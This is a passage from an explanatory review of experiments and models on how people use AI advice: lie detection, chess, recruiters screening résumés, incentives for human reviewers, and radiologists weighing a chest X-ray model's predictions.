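Disclosing the advisers' accuracy made people switch less often to the answers of the two weaker advisers, and their own accuracy no longer fell. It had no detectable effect on people with the 60% adviser, who gained 10 points either way. However, the evidence that disclosure prevented the losses is weaker than it looks. People who knew that their adviser was right only 20% of the time ended at 25%, the same as those who did not know. They had started lower, apparently by chance, and people with fewer right answers have fewer to lose. Across all three advisers, assisted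 accuracy was 38% with disclosure and 37% without, not a significant difference.

People's expectations help to explain this pattern. Those who did not know the adviser's accuracy typically guessed that three of its five picks were right, whichever adviser they had. Disclosing the accuracy therefore corrected people's view of the two weaker advisers but gave them no new information about the best one. These expectations may change over time. In Fu and Hanaki's (2024) *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, and they gave ChatGPT's advice more weight in the first experiment than in a later one. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI detection had changed in between.

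People who were told that the adviser was right 60% of the time still reached only 46% accuracy, when following it every time would have given them 60%. They were, on average, about 60% confident in their own answers, so they saw no advantage in switching, but those answers were right only 36% of the time. Telling people how accurate the AI is can't fix this unless they also know how accurate they are themselves.

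Correcting people's view of their own performance may not be enough either. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which 249 people answered logic questions, some of them after a tutorial on judging their own performance. Among people who had misjudged their performance, the tutorial cut that error by about a third, but it made no detectable difference to how often people were right when the AI was wrong. However, the analysis covers only cases where the advice was wrong, and overconfident people lose most by rejecting correct advice.

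Stating their confidence can't be enough to explain why people did so well with the noisy images, because participants in the lie-detection experiment stated theirs too, and the researchers paid them to state it accurately. The more important differences are probably that the lie-detection participants had no feedback and were barely better than chance at the task.

### When the AI suddenly gets worse

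People who have learned how accurate an AI is can misjudge its advice when its accuracy changes. Liu also re-analysed a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues (2022), in which people made 30 decisions with an AI's advice. For one group, the AI was right 80% of the time for the first 20 decisions and 20% of the time for the last ten.

This group chose a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten decisions before the change and 20.8% of the time in the five after it. The second figure is almost exactly the AI's own accuracy, as it would be if they had followed nearly all of its advice. Their first answers, given before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the loss came from the advice and not from harder positions. In the last five decisions they recovered to 32.8%, regaining about a quarter of the loss.

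Some delay in responding to a collapse in the AI's accuracy is reasonable. Suppose a person can see whether each piece of advice was right, and thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the AI's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 20%. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds of a collapse by four, and each right answer divides them by four. After four wrong answers and one right one, the odds are 64 times higher, which makes a collapse only slightly more likely than not. After eight wrong and two right, they are 4,096 times higher, and a collapse is almost certain. A careful person might therefore follow the AI through most of the first five decisions, but would have good reason to ignore it after ten.

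Liu also reports that only 4 of the 48 players who had scored well enough beforehand to be included (8.3%) got back to 90% of their earlier score. This overstates the failure to adapt, because the earlier score came from working with an AI that was right 80% of the time. A player who ignored the bad AI completely could return to that score only by being nearly as good alone as with the good AI. Ten decisions are also too few to show where the recovery would have stopped. A second group saw the AI improve from 20% to 80%, but Liu uses it only as a comparison, so these figures describe adaptation to worse advice, not to better advice.

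Occasional errors also lower people's accuracy. In two experiments that Liu re-analysed, an AI was wrong on five of 24 cases. On those five, accuracy fell after people saw the advice, from 51% to 34% among 244 people judging art, and from 51% to 44% among 223 people judging skin conditions, who had an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology.

The dermatology group lost less because they accepted less advice, whether it was right or wrong. They corrected only 10% of their own errors when the AI was right and gave up 15% of their right answers when it was wrong. In the art experiment, the rates were 31% and 33%. Neither group showed any ability to tell right advice from wrong, although the five cases with wrong advice may have been unusually confusing. In art, the people who did best when the advice was wrong also tended to do worse when it was right, so participants differed mainly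 in how readily they accepted advice.

### Does the curve flatten?

When the accuracy of the advice is known, we can compare how steep the measured curves are with the calculated steepness. The last column below uses the change from people's own first answers, which partly corrects for differences in difficulty.

| Task | Advice accuracy | Rise in assisted accuracy per 10 points of better advice | Rise in the gain over first answers |
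|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the ten data sets | any level | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Lie detection, accuracy hidden | 20% to 40% | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Lie detection, accuracy hidden | 40% to 60% | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Lie detection, accuracy disclosed | 20% to 40% | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| Lie detection, accuracy disclosed | 40% to 60% | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Chess, first five decisions after the fall | 80% and 20% | 8.1 | – |
| Chess, next five decisions | 80% and 20% | 6.1 | – |

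Accuracy appears to level off only between the 40% and 60% advisers. With disclosure, people reached 44.0% with the 40% adviser and 46.2% with the 60% adviser, and Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. But people judged a different set of five transcripts with each adviser, and they found the 40% adviser's set easier to begin with. They gained 2 points from that adviser and 10 from the better one, so better advice did help them more. The comparison between 44.0% and 46.2% is also imprecise, because even if every decision were independent, the true difference could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 9.

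The same problem inflates the apparent rise from 20% to 40%, because the 20% adviser's transcripts were the hardest. Liu found a similar effect in a trip-planning experiment, where accuracy on cases with wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across conditions. Most of that range was already present in people's first answers.

The image-classification curves rise at every step, with no plateau or clear shortfall. The shortfall is 12 to 14 points for the lie-detection groups with the 60% adviser and about 10 points for the chess players with the 80% AI. The chess experiment has only two levels of AI accuracy, too few to show whether the curve bends between them. *Beyond Accuracy* also has only two levels, and its apparent reversal comes from differences in the AIs' confidence.

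The most accurate adviser in the table was right 80% of the time. The accuracy of people's decisions could still level off as advice improves beyond that, because people would see so few errors that they would have less reason to work through the cases themselves.

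## Recruiters reading résumés: better advice and less effort

In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better advice makes people work less and decide worse. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and decided whether each candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. Dell'Acqua built the résumés from an international survey that also tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer.

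He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The 75% and 85% AIs were real algorithms from an earlier study, while the near-perfect one reported the true answer. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 résumés with feedback, the last eight with the AI's help, and then judged 32 without feedback. The results cover those 32 résumés and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

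| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per résumé | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI were slightly more accurate than those with the 85% AI, and spent 11 seconds longer on each résumé. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each résumé as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer, so "falling asleep" is a slightly misleading name for the difference. The differences in clicks were small enough to be due to chance.

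No group clearly beat its AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI did about as well as it would have done alone. The 85% AI alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than 10 points. It would also have matched the recruiters with near-perfect advice, who rejected about 15% of the recommendations they received, though these were almost never wrong. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

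The table also gives a rough estimate of how many of the AI's errors recruiters caught. With the 75% AI, recruiters could agree 53% of the time and be right 75.4% of the time only if they rejected about 24 of every 25 wrong recommendations and 23 of every 75 right ones. With the 85% AI, they rejected about 8 of every 15 wrong recommendations and 18 of every 85 right ones. The share of errors caught therefore fell from about 95% to about 52%, a much bigger change than the one in accuracy. Recruiters may have put in less effort, or the better algorithm's remaining errors may have been harder to spot. The 95% is also suspiciously high for people who were right only 72% of the time alone, so the 75% AI's accuracy on these résumés may have differed from its average.

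### How certain the reversal is

Accuracy differs by 1 percentage point between the 75% and 85% groups (p = 0.52). The true difference could plausibly range from 4 points in favour of the weaker AI to 2 points in favour of the stronger one.

The case for a reversal depends mostly on the confidence-weighted score. A recruiter who was extremely confident scored 10 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one, with less confident decisions in between. The 75% group scored 0.21 points higher (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustment for experience and initial accuracy). One extra right decision in 100 can add at most 0.09 to the average, so more than half of the gap must come from confidence. Recruiters with the weaker AI were more confident when they were right, less confident when they were wrong, or both. That could be useful to an employer even if it doesn't make the decisions themselves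 more accurate.

Retellings have overstated the result. Recruiters with high-quality AI did about 2 points better than recruiters with no AI, although this difference could also be chance. But Ethan Mollick writes in his book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage Collins quotes, that they decided worse than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all".

Between the first 16 and the last 16 of the main résumés, recruiters' accuracy rose from 74.2% to 76.9% with the weaker AI, from 72.8% to 76.3% with the 85% AI, and from 70.9% to 73.8% with no AI. Dell'Acqua writes in the abstract that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, but these figures show no sign that they learned more than the others. Any extra learning would have had to happen during practice.

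The differences by experience are also uncertain, because the less experienced group contained only 49 people, spread over four conditions. The 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable experience in the field were more accurate with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI (76.3% against 74.2%), while the rest were more accurate with the 85% AI (72.4% against 70.3%). Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced recruiters rely more on their own judgment, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is nearly perfect. With near-perfect advice, experienced recruiters were indeed less accurate than the others (84.1% against 86.7%).

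Collins also points out that the two AIs were described differently beyond their percentages. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that its AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording could have changed how hard people worked. Practicing on eight résumés would have done little to show them the difference between the AIs, since the 85% AI would make about 1.2 errors on average and the 75% AI would make 2. A replication could settle whether the wording mattered by swapping the descriptions. Collins doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in the time they spent.

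In December 2024 Collins described the paper as unpublished, and Harvard's HBS AI Institute cites it as a 2022 working paper. It appears to have no peer-reviewed version or direct replication. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people spend longer on cases when they expect more errors, but only weak evidence that better advice made the recruiters less accurate.

### Why better advice can reduce effort

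Dell'Acqua explains the effect with a simple model. A recruiter can either check a candidate, which always reveals the right answer, or go along with the AI. A check takes effort $C$, measured as a fraction of what a right decision is worth. After seeing the AI's signal, the recruiter believes the candidate is good with probability $P$. The chance of being wrong by going along with the AI is the smaller of $P$ and $1-P$, so a check is worthwhile only if $P$ lies between $C$ and $1-C$. A more accurate AI pushes $P$ outside that range more often, so the recruiter checks less.

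Accuracy can fall because the recruiter stops checking when the risk drops below $C$, not when it reaches zero. In the model, the signal $s$ runs from 0 to 1, with density $as^{a-1}$ for good candidates and $a(1-s)^{a-1}$ for poor ones. A higher $a$ means a more accurate AI. If half the candidates are good, an AI that decides alone is right with probability $1-(1/2)^a$. With $C=0.1$, the model gives these results:

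| AI's accuracy alone | 60% | 75% | 85% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates the recruiter checks | nearly all | 80% | 49% | 16% | 3% |
| Final accuracy | nearly 100% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

As the AI improves, final accuracy falls at first, then recovers because a very accurate AI makes few errors for anyone to miss. Here, between the 75% and 85% AIs, the number of checks falls by almost 40%, but final accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. A large drop in effort can therefore come with a drop in accuracy too small for an experiment like Dell'Acqua's to detect.

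The model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but real recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Someone who carefully checked the 85% AI's recommendations might therefore have overruled more right answers than wrong ones. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that his assumption excludes cases where the AI is better than the person. The model also implies that people work less with a useful AI than with none, but recruiters with the 75% AI worked longer, perhaps because comparing the résumé with the recommendation took extra time.

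*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides separate evidence for the link between confidence and effort. People checking facts put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

How far would effort have to fall to cancel the benefit of better advice? The accuracy formula gives an answer if unaided accuracy means how often people would be right alone with the effort they now put in. At the average take-up rates from the ten data sets, a person who is right 70% of the time unaided reaches 75.4% with an 80% accurate AI. With a 90% accurate AI, assisted accuracy is

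$$0.306 + 0.674\,p_H$$

where $p_H$ is unaided accuracy. At 70% this gives 77.8%. If unaided accuracy slips to about 66.4%, the whole gain from the better AI disappears, and if it slips to 60%, assisted accuracy falls to 71.0%. A fairly small loss of care is enough to turn a rising response curve into a plateau.

But people who put less work into a case may also accept more advice, which would reduce the loss. For the person whose unaided accuracy has fallen to 60%, raising both take-up rates by about 14 points would bring assisted accuracy back to 75.4%. Accepting all the advice would bring it to 90%. The loss is worst for people who stop working carefully but still trust their own first impressions. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, agreement was 21 points higher with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, so his recruiters probably did leave more of the work to the better AI.

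*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, they spend less effort on each project as the AI improves, complete more projects, and produce more in total. If the worker overrates the AI, they cut effort too much, and over some range a more capable AI reduces total output. If the worker underrates the AI, output still rises, but more slowly.

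The results of the recruiter experiment can also look different when judged by total output. At the measured speeds, a recruiter would make about 143 right decisions an hour with the 85% AI and 90 with the 75% AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI would also make more wrong decisions, about 49 an hour compared with 29. An employer with thousands of applications might accept the extra errors, but someone reviewing a fixed set of medical scans would care more about accuracy on each one.

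### When deciding worse is rational

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies whether good advice can make decisions worse even if the person reasons perfectly. It uses a model of rational inattention, in which gathering information takes effort and people gather only as much as is worth that effort. The paper distinguishes the quality of the final decision from the person's net benefit, which is that quality minus the effort of gathering information.

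In their main example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Ten percent of patients are severely ill and gain 3 units from treatment, 30% are at low risk and gain 1, and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3. Untreated patients get zero. The doctor can investigate before deciding, which takes more effort the more uncertainty it removes. The doctor also learns from the AI, without error, whether the patient is severely ill.

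| Average per patient | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the treatment decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of investigating | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net benefit to the doctor | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without the AI, the doctor investigates and finds some of the low-risk patients as well as severe ones. With the AI, the doctor treats every severe case and no one else. Treatment would harm twice as many of the remaining patients as it would help, and the possible gain of 1 is too small to justify the work of telling them apart. The value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, but the doctor's net benefit more than doubles.

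This isn't a mistake from the doctor's point of view, or necessarily from the hospital's, if the time saved is valuable elsewhere. But patients who miss a useful treatment lose, and so does an employer who cares about decision quality but doesn't share the effort. Net benefit doesn't always rise, though. Chen and colleagues construct an example with a different cost function in which advice reduces both decision quality and net benefit.

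Their results limit how often this can happen. If only two states are possible, advice never lowers the expected quality of a rational person's decisions, whatever the payoffs. It also follows that more informative advice never leads to worse decisions, on average, than less informative advice in such cases. Each candidate was either above or below the threshold, so on this theory perfectly rational recruiters should not have shown a reversal.

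Dell'Acqua's model also has two states and a rational recruiter, but it does produce one because it makes a different assumption about the effort of checking. Chen and colleagues assume that checking takes less effort when the person is already nearly certain, because less uncertainty remains. Dell'Acqua assumes that it always takes the same effort. This is probably more realistic for someone who has to read a whole résumé to find an error, since reading takes just as long when the AI is very likely to be right.

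When there are more than two possibilities, the quality of decisions can also fall and then rise as advice becomes more informative. Chen and colleagues prove this by constructing a sequence of signals that first makes the harmful advice more common and then gradually replaces it with the full truth. The proof doesn't show that ordinary improvements to an AI follow this path. The harm can also be tiny. In an example with three high-stakes categories and one routine one, advice draws attention towards the routine category but lowers the value of the decisions by only 0.6%.

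### Paying people to stay vigilant

If reviewers rationally put in too little effort, an employer could pay them to put in more. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that inducing this effort becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, organisations may respond by delaying better AI, removing the human check, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

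A simple version of the problem involves three numbers. Checking an item costs the reviewer *c* in time and effort, the AI is wrong on a share *e* of items, and a check catches an error with probability *d*. A reviewer who earns a bonus *b* for each error caught gains from checking, on average, only if

$$b > \frac{c}{e\,d}$$

With a checking cost of $0.50 and an 80% chance of catching an error, the bonus must exceed $6.25 if the AI is wrong on 10% of items and $62.50 if it is wrong on 1%. People also tend to overlook rare faults even when looking for them. If the chance of catching an error fell to 60%, the bonus at the 1% error rate would have to exceed $83.

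This kind of bonus does not raise the average cost per item, which stays at about 50 cents in both of the original examples because the larger bonus is paid less often. But each error caught costs more, and the reviewer takes on more risk. With a 1% error rate, someone who carefully checks 100 items puts in $50 worth of effort and still has about a 45% chance of earning no bonus. Few people would accept that without extra pay for the risk.

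Rewarding right answers instead of catches steeply raises the employer's average cost. Nearly all answers are right without any checking, so the employer pays for the AI's work as well as the reviewer's. Checking raises the chance of a right answer by only *e* times *d*, so the reward per right answer must also exceed $6.25 or $62.50. The employer pays that reward on almost every item to get 50 cents' worth of effort, and cannot recover the money by charging people to work.

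Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem affects every payment rule that rewards only the accuracy of the final answers, including random spot checks and bonuses for high overall scores. If payment is proportional to accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the error rate. The cost might grow more slowly under more complicated rules, but it must still grow without limit as errors become rarer.

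Yin and colleagues propose that the employer replace a small share of the AI's answers with wrong ones and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a bonus of a little over $12.50 makes checking worthwhile in the example, however accurate the AI is. The employer already knows the right answers to these items, so it can easily verify the corrections.

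Planted errors work only if reviewers can't distinguish them from real ones. If artificial errors are too obvious, reviewers would learn to look for obvious errors and miss subtle ones. Reusing the AI's past mistakes avoids this, but the employer needs a stock of known mistakes, and a very accurate AI makes few. Checking planted errors also takes time that reviewers could spend on real items.

Making the AI's errors easier to predict is cheaper. If an AI is wrong on 1% of all items but every error falls within a recognisable tenth of them, the error rate in that tenth is 10%. Reviewers can then check only those items, and the bonus needed for each error caught drops from $62.50 to $6.25. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Cachon's view that knowing when to leave a task to the AI is a valuable skill in itself. Checking only some items does not help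 with errors that could occur anywhere.

Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier. Halving the effort of a check halves the necessary bonus, but if the error rate falls tenfold, the effort must also fall tenfold to keep the bonus the same. A tool that highlights the relevant line in a résumé might halve the effort, but it is much harder to imagine one that cuts it by 90% without doing the check itself.

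In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses tied more closely to the value of human input improved the joint performance of people and AI. But people also put in more mental effort and completed fewer tasks, and some relied less on the AI even when it was clearly better than they were.

Dell'Acqua suggests that organisations might do best with a less accurate AI, or one designed to keep people attentive, but his results give little reason to choose a less accurate one. Recruiters with the 75% AI did about 1 point better than those with the 85% AI, which may be chance, and they took 60% longer over each decision. Giving up accuracy to keep people alert makes more sense where a person can catch serious errors that the AI would miss, and where the extra errors are easy enough to catch.

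## Radiologists with a model more accurate than most of them

The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé. People can also work as hard as ever and still gain little from good advice, if they combine it badly with what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found this among radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The paper first appeared in July 2023, and the latest version dates from August 2026.

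### How the experiment worked

The 227 radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and 33 were on the staff of Vinmec, a Vietnamese healthcare group. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of each condition on a list and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

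The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each condition it covered. The researchers showed radiologists X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

Before starting, the radiologists studied figures on the AI's accuracy and saw its predictions for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. They knew much more about their AI than most participants in the lie-detection experiment knew about theirs.

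Radiologists' time is expensive, so every radiologist worked under all four conditions, in one of three arrangements:

| Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | 15 different patients under each condition |
| 33 | 60 | every patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | every patient first without the AI, then with it |

In the first arrangement, no radiologist could remember a patient from an earlier reading. The other two arrangements show how a radiologist's assessment of the same patient changes with the AI's help.

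Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists from Mount Sinai to assess every patient. They counted a condition as present if the average of the specialists' probabilities was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel, which could be wrong.

The choice of panel also affects how accurate the AI appears. Agarwal and colleagues measured how well the AI and each radiologist ranked patients who had a condition above patients who did not. The AI did better than 78% of the radiologists when the specialists' judgments were the standard, but better than only 43% to 48% when the standard was the consensus of the other radiologists in the experiment. That consensus probably favours the participants, because they may share mistakes that the AI does not make. Still, the claim that the AI was better than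 most of them depends on trusting the specialists more than the consensus.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

The main results cover two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an unusual appearance of the heart or the centre of the chest). The researchers measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, so a radiologist who gives a 30% probability to a condition the panel judged absent has an error of 0.30.

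Radiologists took the AI's predictions into account, moving their own probability estimates about 18% closer to them. They also spent about 4% longer on each patient, so there is no sign that they worked less. Their average error was 0.226 when they had neither the AI nor the patient's clinical history. It was 0.003 higher with the AI, a difference that could easily be chance, and the true effect is unlikely to be an improvement of more than about 2%. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the error by 4%.

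*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used the same data but counted yes-or-no answers on 15 conditions instead of probabilities on two, and found a small gain. Radiologists agreed with the panel 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it. Part of that gain may come from the third arrangement, in which radiologists using the AI were also looking at the patient a second time.

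The average effect is close to zero because the AI's predictions helped in some cases and did harm in others. Radiologists were more accurate with a prediction than without one when the AI was confident that a condition was absent (a probability below 20%), but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. Too few patients had a prediction above 80% to show the effect there.

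The researchers found a similar pattern when they sorted cases by the radiologist's own view. The AI improved the readings of radiologists who were unsure and worsened the readings of those who were confident that a condition was absent. This is weaker evidence, because some of the pattern could appear without any AI. A radiologist who confidently rules out a condition is usually right, so a second reading that varies slightly at random will tend to be worse. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

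Radiologists also differed in how much they gained from the AI, and about 48% of them improved with it on the two main conditions. Martin found that less accurate radiologists gained more, as did those whose confidence better matched their accuracy when compared with equally accurate colleagues. For either trait, a typical difference between radiologists corresponded to a difference in gain of about half a percentage point. The link with confidence fits the lie-detection experiment, in which people who overrated themselves refused good advice, but the link was not statistically clear in the largest of the three arrangements alone.

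### Underweighting and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the results to two errors, which they call automation neglect and signal dependence neglect. The first is giving the AI's prediction too little weight. The second is treating the prediction as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen.

An example with odds shows how the errors interact. Suppose the odds that a patient has a condition are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at the X-ray. A doctor sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with the condition as in patients without it, so the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI has detected the same shadow and also a fine pattern in the lung, which favours the condition 3 to 1. Together, the AI's two findings favour the condition 9 to 1, but a doctor who has already counted the shadow should count only the 3 to 1 from the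 pattern. The correct odds are 3 times 3, or 9 to 1, which is 90%.

| How the doctor treats the AI's evidence | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only what is new, at full weight | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Ignores the overlap, full weight | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Ignores the overlap, half weight | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Counts only what is new, half weight | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |

Half weight means half on the log scale, so evidence of 9 to 1 counts as its square root, 3 to 1. In this example, a doctor who makes both errors gets the right answer because the errors cancel. Training that corrected only one of them would make the estimate worse. Persuading the doctor to trust the AI fully without mentioning the overlap would raise it to 96%, and explaining the overlap without changing the doctor's distrust would lower it to 84%.

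To measure the errors, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the readings in which the same radiologist assessed the same patient with and without the AI:

$$\log O = b \log L + d \log O_{\text{own}}$$

$O$ is the radiologist's final odds, $O_{\text{own}}$ is their odds without the AI, and $L$ is the strength of the AI's evidence. A perfect reasoner would have $b = d = 1$ and would count in $L$ only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The version that best fitted the radiologists counted the AI's evidence at the full strength it would have on its own, with $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$. This means they gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's about a quarter of full weight.

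At those weights, the doctor in the example would reach odds of about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of 82%. The two errors partly offset each other, but the underweighting has the larger effect.

They don't always have opposite effects. Each of the two main conditions was present in about 15% of patients on average. Suppose a doctor has seen a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 50%. The AI, which has taken account of everything the doctor saw, predicts 30%. The doctor should then lower the probability to 30%. But 30% is high compared with the average patient's 15%, so a doctor who treats the prediction as separate evidence raises the probability instead, to 71% at full weight or 56% at the estimated weight. Underweighting makes the error smaller here, but the doctor still moves in the wrong direction.

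When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their probability estimates after seeing it, whereas a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

Underweighting alone cannot explain this. A doctor who gives their own evidence full weight and underreacts to the AI adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. A perfect reasoner would also have changed any decision that this doctor changes, so the AI can only help. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, perhaps for fear of missing something. That rule would never lower an estimate, but radiologists lowered theirs when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

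The researchers then sorted readings by what double counting should do to them. The last row is a weighted average calculated from the others:

| Expected effect of double counting | Share of readings | Change in radiologists' error | Change for a perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Moves the right way, but may go too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
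| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |
| All readings | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 |

A large improvement on a quarter of the readings almost exactly offsets smaller losses on the rest. Judging by the last column, a perfect reasoner could remove about a third of the error, though some of that gain probably comes from correcting the radiologists' badly scaled probabilities rather than from the AI. On the ranking measure, which ignores scaling, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AI alone scored 0.85, and the best combination of radiologist and AI scored 0.88.

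### How solid the estimates are

The evidence for double counting is stronger than for the exact weights. The version of the equation with double counting fitted the data clearly better than the versions without it, both for the two main conditions and for all the conditions with AI predictions taken together.

The estimated underweighting, by contrast, depends on how the researchers treat the radiologists' own probabilities. After they adjusted these to match how often the condition was actually present, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading, so radiologists appear to underreact to both by about the same amount. The adjusted version fits the data less well, so it does not overturn the main estimate, but "a quarter of the proper weight" is too precise a summary.

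Moehring gives a reason for the unequal weights in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. Radiologists judge X-rays every day, so they learn how far to trust their own judgment, but they have had much less practice at judging an AI. If that is right, they might give the AI more weight after a few years of working with it. The experiment was too short to test this, and radiologists did not find out whether the AI was right.

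Stronger incentives do not seem to help. Some of the radiologists could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but it made no detectable difference to how accurate they were, with or without the AI. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who cares more about being right checks more candidates and makes fewer mistakes, but extra effort may not help someone who combines evidence wrongly.

In an experiment where the AI gave qualitative recommendations instead of probabilities, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that participants put too little weight on the AI, although it was often more accurate than they were.

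### When a weaker model helps more

If doctors and an AI look at the same image, making the AI better at detecting what doctors already see adds little. In the odds example, the AI's evidence was worth 9 to 1 alone but only 3 to 1 on top of what the doctor already knew. Suppose a second AI instead analyses a blood test the doctor has not seen, and its evidence favours the condition 5 to 1. That evidence is weaker alone, but it would raise the doctor's odds from 3 to 1 to 15 to 1, or 94%. The doctor could also correctly treat it as independent.

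Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, develop this into a general theory. They define an AI's value to a person as how much better the person's best possible decisions are with it than without it. That value can be much smaller or much larger than the AI's value alone. With a rare disease, for example, the doctor's evidence and the AI's might each be too weak to justify treatment alone, but strong enough together.

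Their model also shows how overlap changes the response curve for people who double count:

- With little overlap, the AI's help improves decisions even when the AI is weak.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently good one improves them.
- With a lot of overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement. The person should work alone until the AI is good enough to replace them.

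In all three cases, a good enough AI does better alone than with a person, unless people learn to use it better. If an improved AI draws on the same pool of sources as before, the share of its information that the person already has stays about the same. The theory focuses on double counting, so it probably exaggerates the harm for people who also give the AI too little weight.

Moehring suggests training AIs to concentrate on what the doctor is not already looking at, even if that makes them less accurate on their own. This should reduce double counting, but doctors would still underweight the AI's advice. At the weight estimated for the radiologists, the blood test's 5 to 1 evidence would count as only about 1.5 to 1. A hospital would therefore not gain much from such an AI until its doctors trusted it.

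Developers may instead be moving toward models that use both the image and the patient's clinical history. CheXpert did not use the history, partly because privacy rules make such data hard to collect, and history was what improved the radiologists' accuracy. A model that used both would probably be more accurate, but it would share more of its evidence with the doctor.

### Giving each case to the AI or to a doctor

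Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. In either situation, there is little reason to have both work on the same case.

The researchers calculated the best way to divide airspace opacity cases between radiologists and the AI, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm is typically about half as bad as a missed condition. If a missed condition costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not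 see the AI's prediction. The division that minimises mistakes would save $4.90 per case compared with having radiologists read every case alone, and would also reduce harm from wrong decisions.

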